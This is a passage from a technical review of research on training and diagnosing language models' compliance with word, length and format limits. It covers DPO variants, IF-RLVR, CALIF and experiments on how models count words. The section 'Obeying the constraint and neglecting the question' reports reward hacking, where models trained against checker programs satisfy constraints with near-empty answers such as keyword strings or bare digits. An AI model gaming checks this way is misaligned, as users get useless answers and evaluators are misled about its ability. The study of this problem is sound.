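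The shorter answers lowered some scores, particularly on the mathematics tests MATH and AIME, where writing out more steps helps. The team almost always preferred the more concise model in informal trials and accepted the lower scores. After the later reinforcement learning stage, however, the model that had started from the filtered data performed better overall. Its training was also steadier, while runs that started from the higher-scoring, wordier model tended to show signs of instability earlier. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the advantage at 7 billion parameters comes from the 8,000-token limit on answers during reinforcement learning, because a concise model can fit more useful work within it.

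All of this concerns default length. The filter does nothing to teach a model what "at most 50 words" means.

### Word limits before and after DPO

Yuan and colleagues measured obedience to word limits directly. They trained models with ordinary DPO as a baseline for LIFT-DPO, their method of training on pairs with stated limits. Their data were 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the rest the lengths differed by less than ten words. They trained the models first with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on the pairs.

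The table shows the violation rates, in percent, on the two tests with word limits that Yuan and colleagues built.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval-LI, before | After DPO | MT-Bench-LI, before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 62.6 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 71.6 | 58.1 | 27.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2 | 15.1 | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 21.3 |

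The results for the base models are hard to interpret. Before training, Llama 3 8B averaged 1,935 words per answer on AlpacaEval-LI because it often failed to stop. After training it averaged 202. Models normally learn to end an answer during SFT, and Yuan and colleagues give no scores for the models after SFT alone, so we can't attribute the lower violation rate to DPO. On MT-Bench-LI, the same model's violation rate nearly doubled after training.

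It is more informative to compare each trained model's answers with and without a stated limit. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models on the original AlpacaEval requests, which don't mention a limit, and counted how many answers would have exceeded the one given in the other version.

| Model | Words, no limit stated | Words, limit stated | Over the limit, not stated (%) | Over the limit, stated (%) |
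|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base + DPO | 211 | 216 | 60.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama 2 70B base + R-DPO | 187 | 178 | 48.6 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B base + DPO | 188 | 202 | 45.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 296 | 162 | 84.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat + DPO | 218 | 135 | 66.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 303 | 145 | 88.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct + DPO | 308 | 143 | 86.5 | 7.1 |

Yuan and colleagues trained two base models with ordinary DPO, and both effectively ignored the length limit. Llama 2 70B wrote about as much with a limit as without one. Llama 3 8B wrote slightly more with a limit, and exceeded it more often when the prompt stated it than when the prompt didn't.

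Meta's own chat models behaved very differently. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 300 words by default and halved its answers when the prompt set a limit. Ordinary DPO barely changed its default length or its obedience. Llama 2 70B Chat became more obedient after DPO, partly because its default answers became shorter. Stating the limit prevented 67% of its violations before DPO and 77% after.

These results fit the idea that models disobey because they have seen too few examples with limits. The chat models had presumably learned to respond to limits during Meta's tuning, and 3,200 pairs that mostly favoured longer answers did not undo that. The base models had little chance to learn to do so from the same pairs. A much larger preference dataset, such as Olmo 3's, which had about 80 times as many prompts, might have a stronger effect on a chat model.

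R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the DPO formula, didn't solve the problem either. With the penalty's strength, α, set to 0.01, Llama 2 70B exceeded 63.8% of the AlpacaEval-LI limits, hardly fewer than with ordinary DPO. With α at 0.1, as in the table, it exceeded 45.0%. But 48.6% of that model's answers were over the same limits when the prompt didn't state them, so nearly all of the improvement came from shorter answers in general.

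Yuan and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying each length limit by a factor from 0.9 down to 0.1, so that a 150-word limit became 15 words at the lowest setting. The DPO model's violation rate rose to almost 100%, and the R-DPO models' rates rose similarly. They concluded that R-DPO can shorten answers but cannot make them match a requested length.

### Models under 2 billion parameters

Published scores for models under 2 billion parameters improve after preference tuning. This counts against the idea that small models lack the capacity to absorb the tuning without losing other skills, since the damage should be easiest to see in the smallest models.

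*OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, Ai2's page for a 1-billion-parameter model, gives IFEval scores of 50.5% after SFT and 67.1% after DPO. Reinforcement learning then added only 3 points. The preference data were a version of Tülu 3's, so preference pairs that target constraint-following may account for much of the gain from DPO.

Alrashed (2024), in *SmolTulu*, applied the Tülu 3 recipe to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, using length-normalised DPO. One version rose from 61.0% to 67.7% on IFEval and another from 47.8% to 56.6%. A search of the preference data found none of IFEval's prompts, so the model had not been trained on the test itself, though it may have been trained on the same kinds of constraint.

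Alrashed's two versions differed in learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and in batch size, the number of examples per step. With the same base model and data, these settings changed the IFEval score after SFT by 13 points. DPO had a smaller effect, of 7 to 9 points. A small model that scores badly may therefore have been trained with unsuitable settings rather than have too little capacity.

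Gains are smaller with general-purpose pairs. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on UltraFeedback, and its average over IFEval's four scores rose from 17.1% as a base model to 23.0% after SFT and 25.3% after DPO. The gain from DPO is within the margin of error, and they ran each configuration only once. Still, DPO showed no sign of harming obedience, even in a model this small. They also tested seven DPO variants and related methods, one of them their own, and all scored slightly higher than ordinary DPO, with a maximum of 27.2%.

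In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) applied DPO directly to two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and EuroLLM 1.7B, using about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They found that DPO only partly made up for the small models' weakness at following instructions without SFT. A judge model rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, so the result is only weak evidence about compliance with limits.

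### Does DPO harm small models more than large ones?

The closest thing to a comparison across sizes is a set of five models trained on Tülu 3's preference pairs or a version of them. The last column gives the share of each model's IFEval failures that DPO removed, to account for weaker models having more room to improve.

| Model | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
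| OLMo 2 1B | 50.5 | 67.1 | 34% |
| SmolTulu 1.7B, first version | 61.0 | 67.7 | 17% |
| SmolTulu 1.7B, second version | 47.8 | 56.6 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.1 | 78.0 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 80.4 | 29% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 31% |

The 1-billion-parameter model benefited from preference tuning at least as much as the models with 7 or 8 billion. SmolTulu benefited less, but its failure rate still fell. The comparison is rough, because the models had different supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and their testers may have scored IFEval differently. For instance, Ai2 lists an IFEval score of 51.6% for Hugging Face's chat version of SmolLM2 1.7B, while Alrashed lists 56.7%.

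*When Data is the Algorithm* is a better-controlled comparison, but it measures general ability. It applied the same preference sets to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and averaged each model's scores on 14 tests, including IFEval. With the Tülu 3 pairs, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gained the most (4.3 points) and SmolLM2 1.7B the least (1.3). The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained between 2.8 and 3.9 points.

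Some of the other preference sets lowered averages, but only in smaller models. A set of coding pairs lowered SmolLM2 1.7B's average by 1.4 points, and a set called ORPO lowered SmolLM3 3B's by 0.9 points. None of the five public sets lowered the average of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small models may be more easily harmed by unsuitable data, but something about SmolLM's earlier training is an equally good explanation, because all the losses occurred in that family, while OLMo 2 1B and another 3-billion-parameter model improved with every set.

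The two sizes of Olmo 3 show no consistent difference either. DPO lowered the IFEval score of the 7-billion-parameter Think model slightly more than that of the 32-billion-parameter one, but lowered its IFBench score slightly less. Yuan and colleagues trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the smaller ones were Llama 3 models and the larger ones Llama 2 models, which had been trained differently, so their results don't isolate the effect of size.

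This evidence gives no good reason to believe that DPO makes small models less obedient than large ones. But no run tests this effect in isolation, and none of the studies of models under 2 billion parameters reports how often the models break word limits. A proper test would train several sizes from one family on the same SFT data and preference pairs, and count violations before and after DPO. It would also need to tune the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. In Alrashed's experiments, the settings that suited IFEval differed between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so identical settings could make one size look worse for reasons unrelated to its capacity.

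## Training experiments: teaching models to obey length and format limits

Ordinary preference pairs seldom include a length or format limit, so models learn little from them about obeying one. Several research groups have trained models on prompts that state limits, and obedience improved sharply, even in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But models that learned only to satisfy a checking program often gave worse answers.

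### LIFT-DPO

Yuan and colleagues made training data about length limits without writing new answers. Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), takes an existing preference pair, adds a maximum word count to the prompt, and then relabels which answer is preferred.

Suppose that raters preferred a 200-word answer to an 80-word one. LIFT turns this pair into two new ones:

- It sets a limit of 210 words, ten more than the longer answer. Both answers obey, so the 200-word answer still wins.
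- It picks a random limit between 80 and 200 words, such as 120. The 200-word answer now breaks the limit, so the 80-word answer wins, although raters liked it less.

If raters had preferred the 80-word answer, LIFT would set the same kinds of limit and label the 80-word answer as preferred both times. The method skips pairs whose answers differ by fewer than ten words.

The model then trains with DPO on the original and new pairs together. In the example, the same two answers appear in three pairs. The long answer is preferred when the prompt has no limit or a limit of 210 words, and the short one is preferred when the limit is 120. A general preference for long or short answers cannot fit all three cases, so the model has to use the number in the prompt.

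The 3,200 original pairs produced 5,954 new ones. Under the recipe, the preferred answer should change in 1,894 of these, one for each original pair in which raters preferred the longer answer. Yuan and colleagues report 1,083, probably by mistake, since that is the number of pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer.

These are the violation rates, in percent, after ordinary DPO and after LIFT-DPO:

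| Starting model | AlpacaEval-LI, DPO | LIFT-DPO | MT-Bench-LI, DPO | LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 58.1 | 6.1 | 50.8 | 13.8 |
| Llama 2 70B base | 65.8 | 7.1 | 60.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1 | 3.1 | 21.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1 | 2.7 | 24.2 | 6.7 |

LIFT-DPO mainly taught models to follow a stated limit, whereas R-DPO mainly shortened answers in general. When the prompt stated no limit, the LIFT-trained Llama 2 70B base model wrote 220 words on average, and 65.7% of its answers were longer than the limit in the other version of the prompt. When the prompt stated the limit, only 7.1% were too long. The 8B base model's default answers were shorter after LIFT-DPO than after ordinary DPO (158 words instead of 188), but stating the limit still cut its violations from 33.9% to 6.1%. When given a limit, the 8B Instruct model wrote more after LIFT-DPO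 than after ordinary DPO (161 words instead of 143) but broke fewer limits.

The base models' win rates on AlpacaEval-LI more than doubled, almost entirely because the models kept within the length limit more often. Among answers within the limit, the 8B base model won about 12% of comparisons after either kind of training.

When Yuan and colleagues cut the test limits to as little as a tenth of their original size, the LIFT-trained 70B base model still broke fewer than 10% of them. Most limits in its training data were between 50 and 300 words, while nearly all of the tightest test limits were below 50, so its training carried over to much shorter limits. But a reply that stays within such a short limit may not be useful. When a prompt asked for help with handwriting in 20 words or less, a LIFT-trained 8B model replied only that it would be happy to help.

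The training also carried over to other wordings and units. LIFT-DPO used only word limits, all phrased the same way, while IFEval has 22 upper limits on words and 22 on sentences, phrased in various ways. The 8B base model's violation rate on word limits was 63.6% after ordinary DPO and 16.7% after LIFT-DPO. On sentence limits, it was 48.5% and 22.7%. The Instruct model's rate on word limits was only slightly lower with LIFT-DPO, at 25.8% compared with 31.8%, and with 22 prompts that difference could be due to chance. After similar training on "at least" limits, the Instruct model violated 3.2% of lower limits, compared with 19.8% after ordinary DPO.

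The large drop in violations came only with DPO, which also showed the models which answers were worse. After SFT on the preferred answers and their limits, but before DPO, the Llama 2 70B base model still broke 46.7% of the limits. The chat version broke 50.5%, up from 28.2% before any of this training.

### Rewards from a checking program

LIFT works because any two answers of different lengths can be given a word limit that the shorter one meets and the longer one breaks. Few other constraints separate existing answers so easily. For example, two ordinary recipes will both break a rule against using any word twice. RLVR does not need existing pairs, because the model writes new answers during training and a program checks them.

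Pyatkin and colleagues call their version of this method IF-RLVR. They take requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and add one to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 kinds and 29 new kinds that do not appear in IFBench. They use a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. An answer's reward is the sum of its rewards for each constraint, so an answer that meets only some of them can still receive part of the reward.

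The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, 16 in most of these experiments, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 50 words and forbids commas, with one point for each constraint met. Four answers earn 2, 1, 1 and 0 points. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO makes the answer that met both constraints more likely and the one that met neither less likely. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, so computing time is wasted on prompts that are far too easy or far too hard.

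### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Checking programs can also supply data for DPO. To compare DPO with GRPO, Pyatkin and colleagues had five chat models of 8 to 405 billion parameters answer constrained prompts. They then built DPO pairs in which the preferred answer met every constraint and the rejected one broke at least one. They trained Tülu 3 8B on the resulting 31,751 prompts, using either DPO or GRPO.

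| Starting model | Test | Before (%) | After DPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO on IFEval by 9 to 10 points, whether training started from the SFT model or the DPO model. On IFBench it led by only 3.4 points when starting from the SFT model and 1.3 from the DPO model, both within the margin of error for 300 prompts. These results are good evidence that GRPO is better at teaching the kinds of constraint a model practises, but they do not show that it better prepares a model for new kinds.

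Pyatkin and colleagues point out that good DPO pairs are hard to find. The five models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and they tended to succeed on the same easy ones. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% came from prompts with a single constraint and only 2% from prompts with five. This shortage limits what DPO can learn in general, but it cannot explain the gap in the table, since GRPO used the same prompts. A more likely reason is that GRPO kept correcting the model's own latest answers, while DPO learned from a fixed set of answers written by other models.

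The model that had already been through ordinary preference tuning did best. With GRPO, it scored 4 points higher on IFEval than the model that had only had SFT. If preference tuning had given the model habits that interfere with constraints, a short period of training was enough to overcome them.

### New constraints and new numbers

Pyatkin and colleagues' final IF-RLVR version of Tülu 3 8B scored 92.2% on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench. IFBench tests constraints that were not in the training data, and the model scored 19 points higher on it than the starting model did, so it had learned more than a fixed list of rules. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.

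The numerical limits in the training instructions also needed to vary. Training on ranges outside the test's range lowered IFEval scores, but training on a wider range that included it worked about as well as an exact match, and often better. A developer who doesn't know what limits users will set can therefore train on a broad range without losing much performance.

Models need specific training on length constraints. The team repeated the training several times, each time leaving out one category of constraint. The IFEval score fell most when length or keyword constraints were left out, and hardly changed when capitalization or layout constraints were.

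IF-RLVR also works on base models, with no SFT or preference tuning beforehand. Llama 3.1 8B reached 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench this way, and Qwen2.5 7B reached 87.8% and 53.7%. Both IFBench scores are higher than those of the chat models the team trained. However, the base models had learned to reason before answering and had a longer token limit, and these differences, rather than the absence of preference tuning, may explain the higher scores. The trained Qwen2.5 scored 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which makes it close to useless as an assistant.

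For length alone, a reward can measure the size of the miss. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used this one for a target of c words and an answer of L words:

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

With a target of 100 words, answers of 70 and 130 words both score 0.7, whereas LIFEBENCH's scoring rule gives the longer one a higher score. The training also includes an exercise in which the model counts the words in one of its own answers and learns from the correct count. This exercise has the most weight early in training and fades out later.

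The researchers trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 8,732 prompts, with target lengths from 10 to 4,000 words. Scores on three length tests rose by an average of 20.9 points, while scores on four general tests fell by 1.5. The method beat the next-best reinforcement learning approach by 4.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding the right length, and a smaller part from learning to count.

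### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the question

IF-RLVR made Tülu 3 8B more obedient but less helpful. As its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge fell by only one or two points, so it had not forgotten much. The reward did not depend on whether the model answered the question, and in the flower-shop example its answer was only a string of required keywords. The model raised its reward in a way that defeated the purpose of the training, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

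Pyatkin and colleagues also added a preference reward model. An answer that met at least some of its constraints gained a point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate recovered to 31.6%, but IFEval fell to 86.1% and IFBench to 30%. The change restored about five-sixths of the lost win rate but erased more than half of the gain on IFEval and three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Unlike in the theory of length bias, the preference signal here protected quality against a reward that was too narrow.

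Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in smaller and newer models. They trained Tülu 3 8B, and Qwen3 at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. Judge models rated how well each answer dealt with the underlying request, from 1 to 10. These are the averages over the five set-ups:

| Training | IFBench (%) | Answer quality |
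|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.6 |

Quality fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training. Awkward constraints make some loss of quality unavoidable, but the model's earlier answers to these prompts show that it could obey the constraints and still give a better reply. Quality fell most for constraints on individual words, where compliance also improved most. Answers also became much shorter. On IFBench, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers without reasoning shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152.

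Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, tries to preserve quality without a judge model. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. A frozen copy of the model then calculates the per-token likelihood of each answer as a reply to the request alone. These two values define an acceptable range. During training, an answer earns a small bonus if it meets at least one constraint and its likelihood falls within the range. An answer below the range, such as a string of keywords, earns only the ordinary reward, and an answer above it earns nothing.

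The researchers set an upper bound because a model can also exploit a reward for likelihood. When they simply rewarded more likely answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model became repetitive, its answers grew to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. With both bounds, quality stayed at 4.0 and the model's IFBench score rose from 22.2% to 28.8%, compared with 41.4% under ordinary IF-RLVR.

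Across the five set-ups, CALIF kept about 43% of IF-RLVR's gain on IFBench. A better method might keep more, but the result suggests that a good part of the apparent gain in obedience came from models neglecting the question. Results on three broader tests of instruction-following also support this. CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in only 14.

The problem also occurs outside experiments. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, gave a good explanation when it had no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4, and IFBench counted that as a success.

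### JSON and other formats

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, trained three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 60 kinds of constraint, including word limits, punctuation and JSON. Each model wrote several answers to a prompt, and a program sorted them into passes and failures. The researchers then trained the model on its own passes with SFT, and on pairs of a pass and a failure with DPO. They began with one constraint per prompt, then repeated the process with two and three.

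The share of prompts on which Llama 3 8B met every constraint rose as follows:

| Model | One constraint (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 60.4 | 31.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 85.6 | 59.7 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 65.6 | 40.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no extra training | 76.3 | 53.3 | 35.3 |

The trained 8B model beat a model from the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters, but its training had covered the kinds of constraint in the test. The improvement hardly transferred to other benchmarks. Its IFEval score rose from 68.2% to 68.5%, and its score on InfoBench, a general test of instruction-following, fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. Llama 2 7B, which started with much lower scores, improved on both.

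In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the shop's problem, a prompt asks for the advantages of learning to code, with the whole output in JSON. Llama 3 8B at first ignored the format and wrote a numbered list. After the first round of training, it produced JSON but added an introduction and a summary around it. After the second round, it returned only the JSON. The model had no trouble with the format itself, and training could remove its habit of adding text around the data.

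Wang and colleagues also tested SFT and DPO separately. SFT alone raised the one-constraint score to 79.9% over three rounds. DPO alone reached 63.3% after the first round and then fell to 62.3%. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite, with SFT helping little and DPO a great deal. The two studies differ in their models, constraints and sources of answers, so neither method is clearly essential. In both studies, SFT followed by DPO worked best.

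### Coverage and concision in the training data

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored better on most general tests when trained on a varied tenth of the examples than on the full set. The full set did better on some tests, including a mathematics test when the examples came from the WizardLM collection, so pruning can weaken particular skills. Training on a variety of constraints helped in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who prunes a dataset should check that examples with constraints remain.

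Training data can also make a small model brief by default. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the DatologyAI team (2026) trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions about images, using examples chosen to be correct and concise. The models wrote about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length. The largest of the concise models was 69.1% accurate, against 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B. The team did not state length limits in the prompts, so the experiment does not show whether small models will adjust to a requested length.

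### Rufus-Air

By 2026, developers were including constraint training in complete training recipes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's recipe for a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. The recipe's instruction-following stage uses 14,000 single prompts, each with two to six constraints, and 13,000 conversations. A larger model wrote the constraints and the programs to check them. The researchers removed prompts that the model already passed more than 80% of the time and those that the larger model failed four times in a row. An answer earned a reward only if it met every requirement.

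This stage raised IFEval from 90.5% to 94.5% and IFBench from 63.8% to 77.8%. Scores on reasoning tests barely changed. The researchers then trained the model to use tools, and finished with reinforcement learning from a preference reward model. The final model scored 95.4% on IFEval and 76.9% on IFBench, so the preference training did not undo these gains.

The recipe also allows an unusually direct comparison between models of the same size. GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, two other chat models built from the same base model, scored only 33.6% and 29.3% on IFBench in the same tests. The difference of more than 40 points must come from what happened after base training, though the recipes differ in too many ways to credit any one step.

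The choice of requirements also affected length. When the reward covered only what an answer must contain, final answers became shorter during training, because padding sometimes broke a constraint. When Chang and colleagues added optional qualities, for a total of about ten requirements per prompt, the model wrote long, redundant answers that tried to cover them all. In *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write step-by-step instructions, Qwen3 8B also wrote longer answers without a reward for staying near a reference length. Its answers averaged 149 tokens instead of 97, and its score rose from 48.6 to 67.0.

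### Capacity and the constraints that stayed hard

The training results largely rule out lack of capacity as the reason 7- and 8-billion-parameter models overrun ordinary word limits. LIFT-DPO cut an 8B base model's violations to 6% using fewer than 10,000 pairs and no new answers. The 70B model did no better on AlpacaEval-LI. The 8B model had lacked training that tied the number in the prompt to the length of the answer.

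Some constraints remained difficult. After IF-RLVR, Tülu 3 8B met 89.3% of IFEval's length constraints, up from 68.6%, but on IFBench it met only 48.1% of the constraints on words and 36.7% of those on sentences. Models of this size can meet more of these constraints. The Qwen2.5 7B model that learned to reason first reached 67.0% and 71.1%, but its answers were very poor. A small model that can meet a hard constraint or answer well may still struggle to do both at once.

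Wang and colleagues' trained 8B model also did worse when prompts combined constraints. It passed 85.6% of prompts with one constraint and 38.4% of prompts with three. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 63% of the prompts with three. Some of the shortfall may come from the prompts, because the researchers combined constraints at random and a few of them clash.

Exact lengths are hard to hit even with help from a second model. *Length Value Model* (2026) used a separate model to steer Qwen2.5 7B towards a target length as it wrote. The average miss on exact targets fell from 71% to 44%. The targets were in tokens, which may be harder to hit than word counts.

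Larger models can fail in the same way when the instructions are unfamiliar. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model was asked to describe images within changed word ranges. Before any training for the task, it wrote too much in 744 of 800 descriptions. Many descriptions were still too long after SFT and DPO. Biased preference data probably did not cause this, because the failures came before the preference training and, in one set of 426 training pairs, the preferred answers were on average only 0.06 words longer than the rejected ones. The paper proposes training a 32B model on the changed instructions, which would test whether the model had only lacked practice with them.

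## Diagnostic experiments: why a model misses a limit it was given

To keep an answer within 50 words, a model has to detect the limit, plan an answer that fits, track its length while writing, and stop in time. If it writes 70 words, the answer alone does not show which step failed. Researchers have therefore tried to test the steps separately, for example by asking models to count their own words, supplying a running count, or altering a model's internal calculations.

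In these experiments, models usually detect a limit but track the answer's length less accurately as it grows, and patterns learned in training sometimes override the instruction. Small models do worse at some steps, though the evidence often comes from only two model sizes in one family.

### Noticing the limit

The simplest test of whether a model detects a limit is to ask it the same question with and without one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct clearly responded to the limit, while base models trained with ordinary DPO did not, at either 8 or 70 billion parameters.

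Models that reason before answering offer more evidence because they write the reasoning down. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval. It used a separate model, built to rank search results, to score how closely each passage of reasoning matched the constraint. In about half the cases, the closest match came in the first third of the reasoning.

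But for constraints that involve counting or coordinating parts of an answer, this score had almost no correlation with compliance (0.02). The highest average score came from 39 cases in which the model broke the constraint with reasoning but met it without. The reasoning in these cases mentioned the rule, so the failure came at a later step. The score is a rough measure because it shows only whether the reasoning mentions a rule, not whether the model uses it.

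A limit can also lose influence as text builds up between the instruction and the answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three constraints each. In one experiment, they repeated the constraints at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer. The share of problems on which Qwen3 32B met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the share rose from 17.1% to 21.7%.

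The reminder therefore removed 28% of the larger model's failures but only 5% of the smaller one's. The two models differ in training as well as size, but the result does not suggest that small models fail mainly because they forget the instruction. Correct solutions also fell with the reminder, from 70.0% to 63.8% for the larger model and from 31.7% to 22.4% for the smaller, so it may have distracted both models from the problem.

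### Planning an answer that fits

A model that starts writing at once has to choose its points before it can count the words they will take. With reasoning on, it can write a draft first, so comparing its output with reasoning on and off is a rough test of the effect of planning.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* found that reasoning helped Qwen3 with five of IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, including total word count and how often a letter appears. Qwen3's compliance with these five, which the paper calls planning constraints, rose by 5.3 points. That gain is partly a result of selection, because the five were chosen from constraints on which Qwen3 had improved. Tencent's Hunyuan models are a fairer test because their results were not used in the selection. Reasoning raised their compliance with the same five kinds by 20.1 points at 1.8 billion parameters, 16.0 at 4 billion and 10.6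 at 7 billion. The largest model, with 80 billion parameters of which 13 billion are active, gained 16.1.

The smallest model gained the most, as one would expect if small models plan poorly when they have to answer immediately. But the gains don't shrink steadily with size, and they come from a single model family.

The study also looked for the point at which reasoning makes a difference. It used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from a successful run into a failing one. It patched only activity from when the model reads the prompt, before it writes any reasoning. At least one patch repaired 31% of the 59 planning failures that occurred with reasoning off, and 52% of the 156 failures on exact-form constraints, such as using no commas, that occurred with reasoning on. This fits the idea that much of the planning happens while the model writes its reasoning,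 but the two groups failed under opposite conditions and are not directly comparable.

### Keeping track of length

In *BeLLMan* (2025), larger models generally came closer to a requested word count than smaller models in the same family, and GPT-4o came closest overall. The task was to summarise 100 research papers in lengths from 100 to 1,000 words, ten times each. Better planning, counting or stopping could each explain the larger models' advantage.

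In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues tested counting by asking each model to end its answer with a word count. Models that overshot short targets tended to report too few words, while models that undershot long targets reported too many. Both errors move the reported count towards the requested one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its answer was a different length, which suggests that it treated the target as met without counting.

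A model asked how long its text is might repeat the requested number because it is in the prompt. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting 1,000 model-written summaries and asking each model to estimate the length of its own. It tested Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all three gave worse estimates as the summaries got longer. Llama estimated word counts much better than token counts. It also followed word targets more closely, missing them by 33 words on average, compared with 109 tokens for token targets. However, estimating the length of a finished text is a different task from keeping count while writing.

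Xiao and colleagues then used software to insert the number of words so far at the end of each sentence, and the prompt explained what the number meant. In a further version, the prompt also included one worked example. The table shows the average miss, in words, for targets of 100 to 400 words.

| Task and model | No counter | Counter | Counter and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen3 4B | 70.7 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
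| Summaries, Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 21.2 | 51.2 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Biographies, Qwen3 4B | 27.7 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| Biographies, Qwen3 8B | 55.1 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Biographies, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 22.0 | 11.6 |

The counter alone reduced the miss in every row, usually by more than half, so losing count was a large part of the problem. Xiao and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of the counter, and the middle column supports this for the two Qwen models. But with an example, the 4B model came closer to the target than the 8B on both tasks. When targets were in tokens, the counter alone made the 4B model slightly worse, while the counter and example together cut its miss by more than half. The smaller model seems to have needed a demonstration more than extra capacity.

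Meeting the length target could also make an answer worse. On general questions with token targets, adding the counter lowered the judge model's quality rating for Qwen3 8B from 7.8 to 6.8. After SFT on answers with counts inserted, the rating was 8.0, and the model still came much closer to its targets than it had without the counter.

*TASE* (2025) found the same weakness in a wider range of models. Models became less accurate as texts got longer, both when counting the words in a given text and when writing to an exact length. Most were below 10% accuracy when asked for more than 75 words. OpenAI's o3 was the exception and did well at lengths up to 250 words.

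### How a model counts internally

Models receive tokens rather than letters, yet some can wrap text at a fixed line width, which requires counting characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

As the model reads a line, it adds up the lengths of the tokens. It represents the running total as a point on a curve in the space of its internal values, where nearby points stand for similar totals. Different internal features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, then transform the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. Whether the model starts a new line depends on this estimate.

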